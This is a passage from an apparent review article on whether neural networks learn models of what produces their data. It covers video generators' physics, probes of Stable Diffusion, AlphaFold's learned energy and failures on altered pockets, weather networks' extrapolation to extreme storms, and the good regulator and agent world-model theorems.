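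Kang and colleagues conclude that the generators copied the most similar training example, and that colour counted most towards similarity, followed by size, speed and shape. The generators had learned some sort of state representation, since they continued familiar motions accurately. But they hadn't learned that a ball keeps its speed and shape, whatever those are.

More varied data did help the generators combine familiar elements. In another set of videos, several objects fell and collided, and each video used four of eight types of object. When a generator had trained on six of the 70 possible combinations, people judged 67 per cent of its videos of new combinations physically implausible. After training on 60 combinations, the figure was 10 per cent. Adding training videos of balls at some of the speeds between slow and fast also helped. These networks were small by current standards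 and had trained only on simple shapes, so their failures are a poor guide to what later generators can learn.

### What surprises a video network

Most videos don't come with a precise law to check a prediction against, but they do follow rough rules, such as that objects don't vanish, pass through one another or hover in the air. Psychologists test whether infants expect objects to behave this way by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look at each.

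*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method for V-JEPA, a video version of LeCun's JEPA, which predicts representations rather than pixels. V-JEPA learned by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. The researchers then showed it pairs of videos that were identical except for one impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. At each moment they measured its "surprise", the distance between the representation it had predicted and the one it calculated from the actual frames. V-JEPA passed if the impossible video produced more surprise.

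Without any training on the tests, it passed 98 per cent of those in one collection, IntPhys, but only 66 and 62 per cent in two others, where guessing would give 50. A network trained to predict pixels did little better than untrained networks, which Garrido and colleagues take as evidence that predicting in a more abstract form works better. But the pixel-predicting network also differed in other ways, including its training videos, so the comparison doesn't show that predicting pixels caused its poor results.

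V-JEPA did best on tests of whether objects continue to exist and keep their shape. A smaller version scored 86 per cent on the IntPhys tests of whether objects continue to exist, compared with 51 per cent for untrained networks. It did no better than untrained networks at detecting impossible collisions or objects passing through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a network may need to act on objects to learn about them. V-JEPA learns only from video and processes just three or four seconds at a time.

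A network needs surprisingly little video to learn this. A version trained on 128 hours of different videos, repeated many times, passed more than 70 per cent of the IntPhys tests for every property. So a network can learn to expect objects to persist without the built-in notion of an object that some psychologists believe infants have from birth. But the test only shows which of two events the network predicted less well, so a network could detect a vanishing ball without being able to predict how fast a ball should fall.

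### Lamps in an earthquake

To continue a video correctly, a generator has to infer the state from the given frames, apply the law that governs how the state changes, and carry the new state forward to the next step. A failure at any of these makes the video wrong, so a wrong video isn't enough to show that the generator failed to learn the law.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, tested these abilities separately. They fine-tuned six large video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Each generator was given a picture of the lamp and a record of how its support moved, and produced 12 seconds of video, two seconds at a time. Before fine-tuning, none of them could make the lamp swing normally. The training error measured only the difference between the generated and simulated videos, with no term for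 the laws of motion.

Once the support stops moving, and ignoring friction, the lamp's angle $\theta$ obeys

$$\ddot\theta = -\omega^2 \sin\theta$$

where $\ddot\theta$ is the angle's acceleration and $\omega$ depends on the lamp's length. For small swings, $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$, and every swing takes the same time. For larger swings, $\sin\theta$ is noticeably smaller than $\theta$, so the lamp returns more slowly. If $\theta_0$ is the largest angle and $T_0$ the time for a very small swing, then

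$$T \approx T_0\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16}\right)$$

This effect, called softening, makes a swing of 60 degrees about 7 per cent slower than one of 10 degrees. It accounted for only 0.74 per cent of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos. Only 1 per cent of the two-second clips showed a swing beyond 45 degrees.

All six generators reproduced the lamp's resonance, its tendency to swing most when the ceiling shakes at the lamp's natural frequency. Five also kept the lamp on the arc of a circle, although the support moved only sideways and nothing in the input specified how far the lamp should rise. When the researchers supplied two seconds of a true swing, the same five reproduced the softening. The swings they generated still showed most of the softening when the supplied swing came from an imaginary pendulum without it, so they had not simply copied the timing of those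 two seconds.

Only a generator called Wan reproduced the softening from a single picture of the lamp at a large angle, and it did so in only three of four repetitions. The others shrank the swing or got its timing wrong, and two of them, Hunyuan and Helios, left the lamp motionless whenever it started at 60 degrees. Both made it swing correctly when given two seconds of its earlier motion. They had learned the law but failed to infer the state from the picture, which shows the lamp's position but not its speed. In the training videos the lamp always started at rest, and all six generators could start it from small angles.

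Fine-tuning may have contributed to Hunyuan's failure. Li, Wang and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, most of the model's ordinary videos that should have contained movement were also still.

Most of the remaining error carried over from earlier steps. Each generator started every two-second step from its own last two seconds of video, so a lamp that was slightly late in one step was still late in the next. When the researchers replaced these frames with the true ones, the error in the lamp's sideways position after the first two seconds fell by 61 to 76 per cent. When they froze the history at its last frame, which kept the lamp's position but removed its motion, the error became about ten times as large.

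The training lamps were equivalent to simple pendulums between 0.81 and 1.51 metres long. Unlike the generators that copied the closest training example, Wan, Hunyuan and Helios went beyond this range when tested on lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. Their swings always had the timing of a pendulum shorter than 0.81 metres in the first case and longer than 1.51 metres in the second. The models inferred the length from the picture, even when the researchers supplied a false number for it. Wan could also make a lamp in a photograph of a real room swing with approximately the right timing.

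The generators' earlier training on large collections of video was probably important. Li, Wang and colleagues also trained two networks on the lamp videos without this earlier training. On test videos similar to the training data, these networks made about half as much error as Wan, and they reproduced the softening when given a history. But when a picture contained three lamps, the networks merged the lamps into one in the centre, where the lamp had been in every training video. All six large generators kept the lamps separate, and at least three gave each lamp its own rhythm.

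The researchers count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in new cases, and they did not look for it in the activations. By that standard, five generators learned a dynamics model that applies beyond their training data. But they learned it from thousands of videos of one type of object, and the same method worked less well for sudden events. In another test, Wan learned to show a block rocking on the floor during an earthquake. A real block loses speed each time it strikes the floor, but Wan's block lost less than a third of the speed it should have. Supplying the true history did not fix this, so the fault was probably in the learned dynamics rather than the state.

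### Forty experiments

The lamp study shows what generators can learn from suitable videos. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, a benchmark published in October 2026, Gao, Liu and colleagues tested how well generators follow physical laws without such training. They gave eight generators an initial picture and a text prompt for each of 40 experiments, then measured whether the resulting videos obeyed the relevant law.

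They chose relationships that don't require the true scale of the scene. For example, a ball thrown at speed $v$ and an angle of 45 degrees rises to a height $H$ and lands at a distance $R$, where

$$H = \frac{v^2}{4g}, \qquad R = \frac{v^2}{g}, \qquad \frac{H}{R} = \frac14$$

and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The ratio is the same for any speed and any strength of gravity, so a program can measure it in pixels.

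Each video also received a consistency score $C$ from 0 to 100, from a separate AI model that checked whether the objects persisted and the experiment was visible. If $P$ is the score for physics, the total was

$$
S = \begin{cases} 0.15\,C + 0.85\,P & \text{if } C \ge 80\\ 0.15\,C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

The best generator, Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89, and the lowest average was 18.81. Simulated videos that obeyed the laws scored 97.5 for physics, so the measurements were not the main reason for the low totals.

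The results varied widely between experiments. All eight generators scored above 93 for water in connected vessels, where the surfaces should settle at the same height, but they averaged only 27 for a falling ball. Every video of the ball passed the first check, for consistency, so the balls fell visibly and smoothly, but usually with the wrong acceleration. Most generators also failed with melting ice. When floating ice melts, the water level stays the same, but if the ice contains a stone, the level drops, because the stone sinks and displaces less water than it did while the ice held it up. Seedance scored 96 for plain ice, but no generator scored above 15 for ice with a stone.

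Seedance's average of 57.76 doesn't measure the share of physics it has learned. The vessels may be easy because a generator can succeed by keeping the water nearly still, and a video in which the ice never melts gets no credit for physics even if the generator could have shown the right water level. Gao and colleagues also compared pairs of videos. In 52 per cent of cases, counting ties, their program agreed with a human judge about which video was more realistic. Two human judges agreed with each other in 57 per cent, so small differences between generators' scores mean little.

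Every experiment starts from a single picture, so the scores also mix failures to infer the state with failures to apply the law. Hunyuan, whose lamp stayed frozen at 60 degrees after fine-tuning, scored 74 on the benchmark's large-swing pendulum experiment, the second-best result of the eight. That experiment used Hunyuan without the earthquake training, and the prompt described how the pendulum should move.

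## Do image, weather and protein networks learn what produces their data?

Image, weather and protein networks learn much about what produces their data, but much of what they learn holds only in conditions similar to those in training. Researchers have decoded the depth of a scene from an image generator and found that a weather network turned the wind correctly around an area of low pressure. Other networks in the same fields have classified objects by texture when they should have used shape, failed to forecast storms stronger than any in their training data, and predicted that a molecule would stay in a protein pocket that no longer had room for it.

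### Depth in flat pictures

A photograph is a flat image of a three-dimensional scene, so a network trained to produce pictures might learn about depth even if nothing in its training data records it. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for representations of depth in the first version of Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text prompts.

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. It works on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate network then turns into pixels. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures, using 15 steps for each, and kept 617 after discarding those that were corrupted, offensive or without any depth. The pictures do not show real scenes, so Chen and colleagues could not measure true distances. They used one outside network, MiDaS, to estimate the relative depth of each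 point in the finished pictures, and another to mark the main object. They then trained linear probes to predict the depth estimates and the marked object from Stable Diffusion's activations.

They scored the outline of the main object by its overlap with the marked area, where 1 is a perfect match. The probes averaged 0.85 at the last step, while the best probe on a network with random weights reached 0.30. For depth, the corresponding errors were 0.47 and 0.95.

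The probes did almost as well after five steps, when the picture still looks like noise to a person. MiDaS could not estimate the depth from the unfinished pictures until step 11. Chen and colleagues also probed the network that turns the compressed picture into pixels. At step five, the probe on that network scored only 0.15 for the main object, against 0.84 for the probe on the generator. The generator had evidently computed a layout that a simple probe could not find in the compressed picture, so this state representation probably counts as learned under the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

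To test whether the generator used the layout, Chen and colleagues moved the main object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. They adjusted the activations in the first five steps until the probe's output matched the new outline, and left the prompt and starting noise unchanged. The median score for overlap between the object and the new outline was 0.69 in the new pictures, compared with 0.46 in the originals. A similar edit to the depth map cut the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. Chen and colleagues did not compare these edits with random ones, but a random edit is unlikely to move an object to a spot chosen in advance.

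The results show that a network trained on flat pictures can represent the layout of a scene and use that representation. They do not show how accurate the representation is, because the depth labels are another network's estimates. The representation also covers only the scene's state, not its dynamics.

### Texture and other shortcuts

A network trained only to name what is in a picture can do so without learning what produced the picture. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. Most people who saw a cat with an elephant's skin called it a cat, but networks trained on ImageNet photographs tended to call it an elephant. In ordinary photographs, elephant skin nearly always belongs to an elephant, so a network can usually recognize one by its texture.

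The networks could learn shape. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, texture no longer indicated the right answer, and a network of the same design learned to rely mostly on shape. In a review the following year, they collected many other examples of shortcuts, including classifiers that recognised cows on grass but missed them in unusual places such as a beach.

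The task probably explains much of the difference from Stable Diffusion. A classifier outputs one label and can ignore whatever doesn't help to choose it. A generator has to draw the cow, the grass and the horizon so that they fit together, which is easier if it represents where everything is. The comparison is loose, however, because the networks also differ in size and training data, and Geirhos and colleagues tested the classifiers' answers, not their activations.

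### Do different networks converge?

If networks learn what produces their data, different kinds of networks should represent the same things in similar ways. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that this is already happening. According to their Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances, networks represent things more similarly as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality.

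Their main measure compares neighbours. Take $n$ photographs with captions, and give the photographs to an image network and the captions to a language model. For each item $i$, let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ other items with the most similar activations in the first network, and $N_B(i)$ the same for the second. The score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

If $k$ is 10 and the two networks share four of the ten items they each place closest to a picture of a harbour, that picture contributes 0.4. Scores between language models and image networks rose with capability, but only to about 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether that score was high or low.

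Similarity scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to convergence, and Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with more layers have more chances of a good match by luck. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that the pairs no longer belonged together, then used the resulting scores to correct the real ones. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises the corrected results. Measures of overall similarity mostly stopped rising with network size, but larger networks still agreed more about which items are neighbours, though not about how close those neighbours are.

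The correction is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting the best match over many layers can by itself remove a rise in overall similarity, so they consider it an open question whether networks converge in this stronger sense. They also point out that Huh and colleagues claimed a very strong form of agreement but supported it with neighbour overlap, one of the weakest forms.

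Even clear convergence would not show what the networks have in common. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that they may share spurious correlations rather than an understanding of reality. For instance, two classifiers that both rely on texture would place an image of a cat with elephant skin near the same images of elephants.

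Networks can also be similar because they share a design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found that untrained networks scored 0.864 on a common measure of overall similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. A high similarity score alone therefore doesn't show that two networks have learned the same thing, or that they have learned anything. This result doesn't explain the rise in neighbour agreement, which Gröger and colleagues found with a different measure.

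### Recognising a well-folded protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Forces between its atoms fold it into a particular shape, normally the one with the lowest free energy, which is roughly the most stable. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence, often almost as accurately as experiments can determine it.

AlphaFold might predict a protein's shape without having learned any physics, because its input normally contains strong evidence about that shape. Along with the protein's sequence, it receives an alignment, which is a collection of sequences from related proteins. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other advantageous. Positions that change together across the alignment are therefore likely to be close together in the folded protein.

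Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argue that AlphaFold has also learned to score how well a shape suits a sequence, which they call a learned energy function. They think AlphaFold needs the alignment mainly to search for the right shape, because a chain could fold in too many ways to try them all, even with a perfect scoring function.

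To test this, they withheld the alignment and gave AlphaFold a sequence together with a decoy, a candidate shape that might be right or badly wrong. They hid which amino acids the decoy was made of, because AlphaFold had been overconfident when it could see that they matched the sequence. AlphaFold then produced its own shape, along with two estimates of that shape's accuracy, known as pLDDT and pTM. Roney and Ovchinnikov gave each decoy the score

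$$\text{pLDDT}\times\text{pTM}\times\text{TM}(\text{decoy},\text{output})$$

where TM measures the similarity of two shapes and is 1 if they are identical. The last term lowers the score if AlphaFold abandoned the decoy for a different shape.

They did this for 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. The ranking by this score and the ranking by true accuracy had an average correlation of 0.925, compared with 0.760 for the hand-written energy function of the program Rosetta and 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built to judge protein shapes. Yet when AlphaFold had neither an alignment nor a decoy, the shapes it predicted for these proteins had an average TM score of only 0.408, so it could identify good shapes that it couldn't find itself. Roney and Ovchinnikov also tested it on a fresh sample of proteins from CASP14, a protein structure prediction competition, and it beat every specialised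 method at choosing among their decoys.

AlphaFold learned an "energy" function only in a loose sense. Roney and Ovchinnikov use the term for any function that has its best value near a protein's true shape and generally tracks how likely a shape is, not for physical free energy. A network could learn such a function from which arrangements are typical of natural proteins, without representing the forces that produce them. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, which tests whether AlphaFold can predict which proteins bind to the protein LC8, also finds evidence of a learned energy function. But it concludes that the function probably resembles the natural one only near its minima, which are the stable shapes. Such a function also isn't a dynamics model, because it can be used to predict which shape a protein ends up in but not how it gets there.

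### Pockets that no longer fit

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on the surface of a protein, and newer networks such as AlphaFold 3 predict the structure of the protein and the smaller molecule together. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four of these networks by disrupting the pockets. In one protein, CDK2, which binds ATP, they replaced all 11 amino acids that touch the ATP with glycine, which is so small that it leaves the pocket nearly bare; with phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill it; or with amino acids as unlike the originals as possible. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often the ATP should stay in place.

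| Pocket | Simulated probability that ATP stays | Where the networks put the ATP |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.61 | In the pocket |
| Glycine | 0.42 | In the pocket, in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine | 0.00 | In or near the pocket |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 | In the pocket |

The glycine result is a milder failure than it may look, because the ATP should still be there in 42 per cent of cases. The other two results are plainly wrong, and several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. When Masters and colleagues altered the pockets of 285 protein complexes in the same ways, AlphaFold 3 kept the small molecule in place in more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly.

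The networks were somewhat sensitive to chemistry. In another test, Masters and colleagues made glucose steadily less suited to its pocket by attaching methyl groups one at a time. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the glucose out. Chai-1, one of the other networks, moved it out at the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues count in its favour. But in their own simulation, the glucose still had a 0.81 probability of staying after the first group, and this fell to 0.06 only after the second, so Chai-1 seems to have moved it out too early.

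Masters and colleagues suspect that the alignment partly explains what they found. Changing 11 amino acids in a long chain very likely won't change which related proteins a search returns, so most of the network's input stays the same. This would also reconcile their results with those of Roney and Ovchinnikov, who had removed the alignment. AlphaFold may be able to assess how well a shape fits a sequence but rely on the alignment whenever it has one.

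A larger experiment partly supports this explanation. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, mutated 200 proteins, choosing the changes to be as disruptive as possible. AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold, on average, for single-chain proteins with 40 per cent of their amino acids replaced. With 20 per cent replaced, its average confidence was 0.62, above the usual threshold for a trustworthy prediction. Its predictions were also largely unaffected by mutations known to make certain proteins switch to a different fold. ESMFold, which doesn't use alignments, changed its predictions after far fewer replacements, though nobody has checked whether the new shapes were right.

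Feldman and colleagues think AlphaFold may depend heavily on structures memorised in training, and *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* explains some of AlphaFold's successes the same way. But Feldman and colleagues found AlphaFold 3 just as insensitive to mutations in proteins with no close relatives in its training data. Memorising particular proteins can't easily explain that, so the alignment seems the more likely cause, at least for those proteins.

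### Weather that never happened

Weather networks are explicit models of how the atmosphere changes over time. They take the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure across the globe and predict the same quantities some hours later. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Conventional forecasting programs calculate the motion of the air from equations, but these networks learn from the data alone. They now match or beat the conventional programs on standard tests.

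Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, asked whether one of them, Pangu-Weather, had learned how the atmosphere behaves or only which weather patterns tend to follow which. They started from the average state of the atmosphere in a season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. Left alone, the network would begin to change this average, so they subtracted that change at every step. If $N$ is the network, $\bar x$ the average state and $f$ an optional push from outside, such as steady heating, then

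$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - \big[N(\bar x) - \bar x\big] + f$$

Without a disturbance, the average state stays exactly the same, so any weather that develops must come from one that the researchers add. The effects of a local disturbance spread outwards from its source at realistic speeds. The researchers had expected it to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the network's training ruled that out.

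The most telling test began with an area of low pressure at one level of the atmosphere and no accompanying wind. Real air would start to flow towards the low pressure, and the Earth's rotation would gradually turn it until it blew around the area instead. The network predicted the same behaviour. After one hour the air was moving inwards at about 5 metres per second. After three hours it had reached 10 metres per second and turned clockwise, and after six it was blowing nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure. At the equator, where rotation has much less effect, it turned more slowly. Outside the tropics, wind and pressure are normally close to balance, so the network's training data can have contained few if any cases like this. Its predictions held up when the pressure was changed without the usual wind, as a causal model's should.

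A test with hurricanes is less conclusive. In the network's forecasts, a patch of low pressure in the tropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane only if it was at least about 5 hectopascals (hPa) deep, and it died away when Hakim and Masanam removed all the water vapour. This fits the physics, since hurricanes draw their energy from water vapour, but a network that had learned only that hurricanes and dry air don't occur together in its training data would have made the same prediction.

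Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier research, not with the same experiments in a physical model, and describe the agreement as qualitative. A later paper, *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025), however, reports that Pangu-Weather strongly damps small random disturbances and cites earlier work showing that it has no "butterfly effect", the growth of tiny differences into completely different weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) concludes from tests of four newer networks that such networks need better physical constraints.

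The answer also depends on the network. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tested four networks by giving them perfect values for one quantity, such as temperature, partway through a 60-day forecast. It then checked whether their predictions of other quantities improved, as the physics would require. In two general-purpose networks, the correction carried over to other quantities in a physically sensible way, even in the tropics, but the four networks behaved very differently.

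*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) examines the internal activations of GraphCast, a weather network from Google DeepMind. MacMillan and Ouellette trained a second network to rewrite the activations at each point on the globe as a combination of at most 32 of 4,096 features. One feature was active at tropical cyclones in all the major ocean basins. As a cyclone detector, it scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. Strengthening or weakening this feature made the predicted storm stronger or weaker in a physically consistent way.

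Another feature followed the extent of Arctic sea ice through the year, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. The network may have inferred the ice from its inputs, or the feature may only track the time of year, which would look much the same because the ice grows and shrinks with the seasons. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that they found only a correlation.

### Storms missing from the training data

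A network that has learned the physics of cyclones should be able to forecast one stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by training the FourCastNet network from scratch 25 times, five times on each of five versions of the ERA5 weather dataset. The first version was complete. The second left out every moment when the pressure was below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. The third was the same size as the second but kept the strong storms. The last two each lacked strong storms in only one ocean, the western Pacific in one version and the North Atlantic in the other.

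They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones with pressures below 970 hPa. Networks trained on the complete data, or on the shorter data with strong storms, forecast the strengthening fairly well. Those trained without strong storms barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When a storm was already stronger than any in their training data at the start of the forecast, these networks predicted that it would weaken. The video generators that sped up or slowed down a ball until it matched their training videos made a similar mistake.

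Standard measures of accuracy did not reveal the problem, because all the networks were about equally good at forecasting ordinary weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of the strong ones. The training data without strong tropical storms still included many equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics, but these did not help the networks, presumably because those storms work differently. A tropical cyclone runs on the heat released by condensing water, whereas storms at higher latitudes get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air.

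Networks trained without strong storms from just one ocean forecast that ocean's strong storms much better than networks trained without strong storms from any ocean. The first group forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms, even though their inputs implicitly reveal which ocean a storm is in. They had evidently learned something about cyclones that applies across oceans.

What they learned was not quite the physics, however. Above the lowest layer of air, the wind in a cyclone approximately satisfies

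$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

where $V$ is the wind speed, $r$ the distance from the centre, $Z$ the height at which the air has a given pressure, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $f$ a term for the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side combines the outward effects of circling the storm and of the Earth's rotation. The cyclones in ERA5 obey this balance. In the forecasts, it broke down within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and training on the complete data didn't noticeably help. A network can therefore forecast a strong cyclone's development fairly well while getting the relation between its wind and its pressure wrong.

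### New places and new extremes

In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai about 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The previous maximum for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres, but the weather networks GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 five days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, considered two explanations. The networks might have extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai, or they might have applied what they had learned from equally heavy storms elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. The training data included many such storms from the rest of the Northern Hemisphere.

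To find out, they trained GraphCast a little further on altered data, in which no storm of this type outside the Dubai area brought more than 30 millimetres of rain. They left the Dubai data unchanged. The network still predicted the right winds and pressures for April 2024, but its rainfall forecast dropped to just over 30 millimetres, so its original forecast must have relied on storms elsewhere.

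The experiment is weaker evidence that the network cannot extrapolate. In the altered data, such storms never bring more than 30 millimetres of rain, however much moisture they carry. Even a network that had correctly learned how moisture turns into rain, and could have extended that rule to heavier storms, would have unlearned it from this data. The earlier cyclone experiment is more convincing on this point because it removed strong storms without falsifying the data on weaker ones.

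GraphCast also predicted too little rain for storms comparable to the heaviest in its training data from any region. For five storms that brought 90 to 100 millimetres, it predicted only 30 to 60, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the rarity of such storms and partly to networks' tendency to smooth out fine detail, which lowers the predicted peaks.

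Training these networks to minimise squared error makes smoothing worse, because they do best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature in a city is equally likely to reach 38 or 42 degrees, and the record is 41. The best single forecast is 40, so the network would miss the new record if the temperature reached 42. Newer networks output a range of possible outcomes instead, and could forecast a 50 per cent chance of a new record.

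This difference has overturned one of the main findings against weather networks. Another group reported earlier in 2026 that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third network underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and by more when the record fell by a larger margin. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that even a perfect forecast of the average will show this pattern if it is judged only on days that turned out to be extreme. They used the local records of 2022 to test four networks that output a range of outcomes. These networks beat the leading physics-based system on heat and cold in almost every comparison. Their advantage grew with the margin for heat, partly because the physics-based system predicted too many extreme records, but shrank for wind. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction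 models*, found the same for heat in every region, and measurements from weather stations confirmed it.

Some comparisons are less favourable, and the results depend on the choice of measure. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that networks of the older type tend to score best when the measure penalises false alarms heavily, and physical models tend to score best when it covers only the extremes that occurred. The training data matter too. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a network that was trained on a database of cyclones as well as ordinary weather data and now predicts cyclone strength better than specialised physical models do.

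This is consistent with the experiment with missing cyclones, because a local record is often ordinary weather somewhere else. If a northern city has its hottest June day ever, the training data may contain thousands of hotter days in similar weather further south. A successful forecast counts as extrapolation only if the event is stronger than any of its kind in the whole training set, and FourCastNet failed that test for tropical cyclones.

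The ruined protein pockets are harder to place on this scale. They were not stronger versions of familiar pockets, and natural selection is unlikely to have preserved them anywhere, so the networks had no similar cases to learn from. Hakim and Masanam's windless area of low pressure was also unlike anything in the training data, yet Pangu-Weather handled it well, possibly because the wind, pressure and temperature were each within the usual range and only their combination was new. The network could then have applied relations it had already learned for each small region and time step. The protein networks, however, had an alignment that still supported the old answer.

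Sun and colleagues suggest that translocation may be a kind of interpolation inside the network. If GraphCast's activations for a storm over Dubai resemble those for a storm over Florida, then a storm unprecedented in Dubai may still be similar, within the network, to storms in its training data. They have not tested this, but a probe trained on storms in one region and applied to storms in another could show whether the network represents both in the same way.

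## Must a capable system learn a model of its world?

An agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. Richens and colleagues proved this in 2025 by showing how to calculate the probabilities of those responses from the agent's choices. Their theorem does not show that the agent stores these probabilities or uses them to plan. Most of the systems described so far also do not meet the theorem's assumptions. An agent that only reacts, or that pursues a single goal, may need to learn much less.

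### The good regulator theorem

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anyone who designs a complex regulator has to build a model. They concluded that the brain, which regulates an organism's chances of survival, must form models of its environment.

In their setup, situations arise with fixed probabilities, the regulator responds, and the situation and the response together determine an outcome $z$. Regulation is successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measured by entropy:

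$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more scattered.

Suppose a heating system sometimes switches on in cold weather, which brings the room to 20 degrees, and sometimes stays off, which leaves it at 15. The temperature would vary less if the system favoured whichever of the two is already more common overall. A regulator that makes the entropy of its outcomes as low as possible therefore produces a single outcome for each kind of weather. If it can produce that outcome in two ways, such as with a gas heater or an electric one, it can always use the same heater without changing the outcome. So the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response to each situation. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because a mapping from situations to responses fully describes its behaviour.

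However, a rule that assigns an action to each situation is a policy, and a policy can exist without a model. As Richens and colleagues point out, the rule could even assign the same action to every situation. In a deep cellar that stays at 12 degrees all year, the best regulator does nothing, and under this definition doing nothing counts as a model of the weather. The measure of success is also strange, because a heating system that always keeps the room at 5 degrees scores as well as one that always keeps it at 20.

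Conant and Ashby admit that more complicated regulators can do equally well without being models. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, therefore conclude that the theorem does not establish what the paper's title claims. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), wrote that the paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper".

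The theorem is of little use for neural networks. It lets the regulator's response depend directly on the situation, whereas a network usually has to infer the situation from its inputs, and a state representation would help with that. Li and colleagues found the theorem's spirit inspiring but think its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

### Agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues started from an agent that can pursue many goals instead of one that controls a single quantity. They assumed an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ never changes. The agent sees the whole state and does not choose its actions at random.

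A goal consists of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. Each sub-goal is an action to take or a state to reach, either now, at the next step or eventually. The depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, or do the same with the rooms swapped. This goal has a depth of three because each alternative has three sub-goals.

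The failure rate $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent must satisfy

$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{success of the best possible agent})$$

If the best possible robot would achieve a goal 60 per cent of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this robot must achieve it at least 54 per cent of the time. The theorem makes no assumptions about the agent's design or training.

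### Reading probabilities from choices

Suppose researchers want to find the probability $P$ that a robot vacuum cleaner gets over the sill of the bedroom door on each attempt. They give the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can turn left and then get over the sill in at most $k$ of ten attempts, or turn right and then get over it in more than $k$ of ten. The turn does not affect the attempts, but it shows which alternative the robot has chosen.

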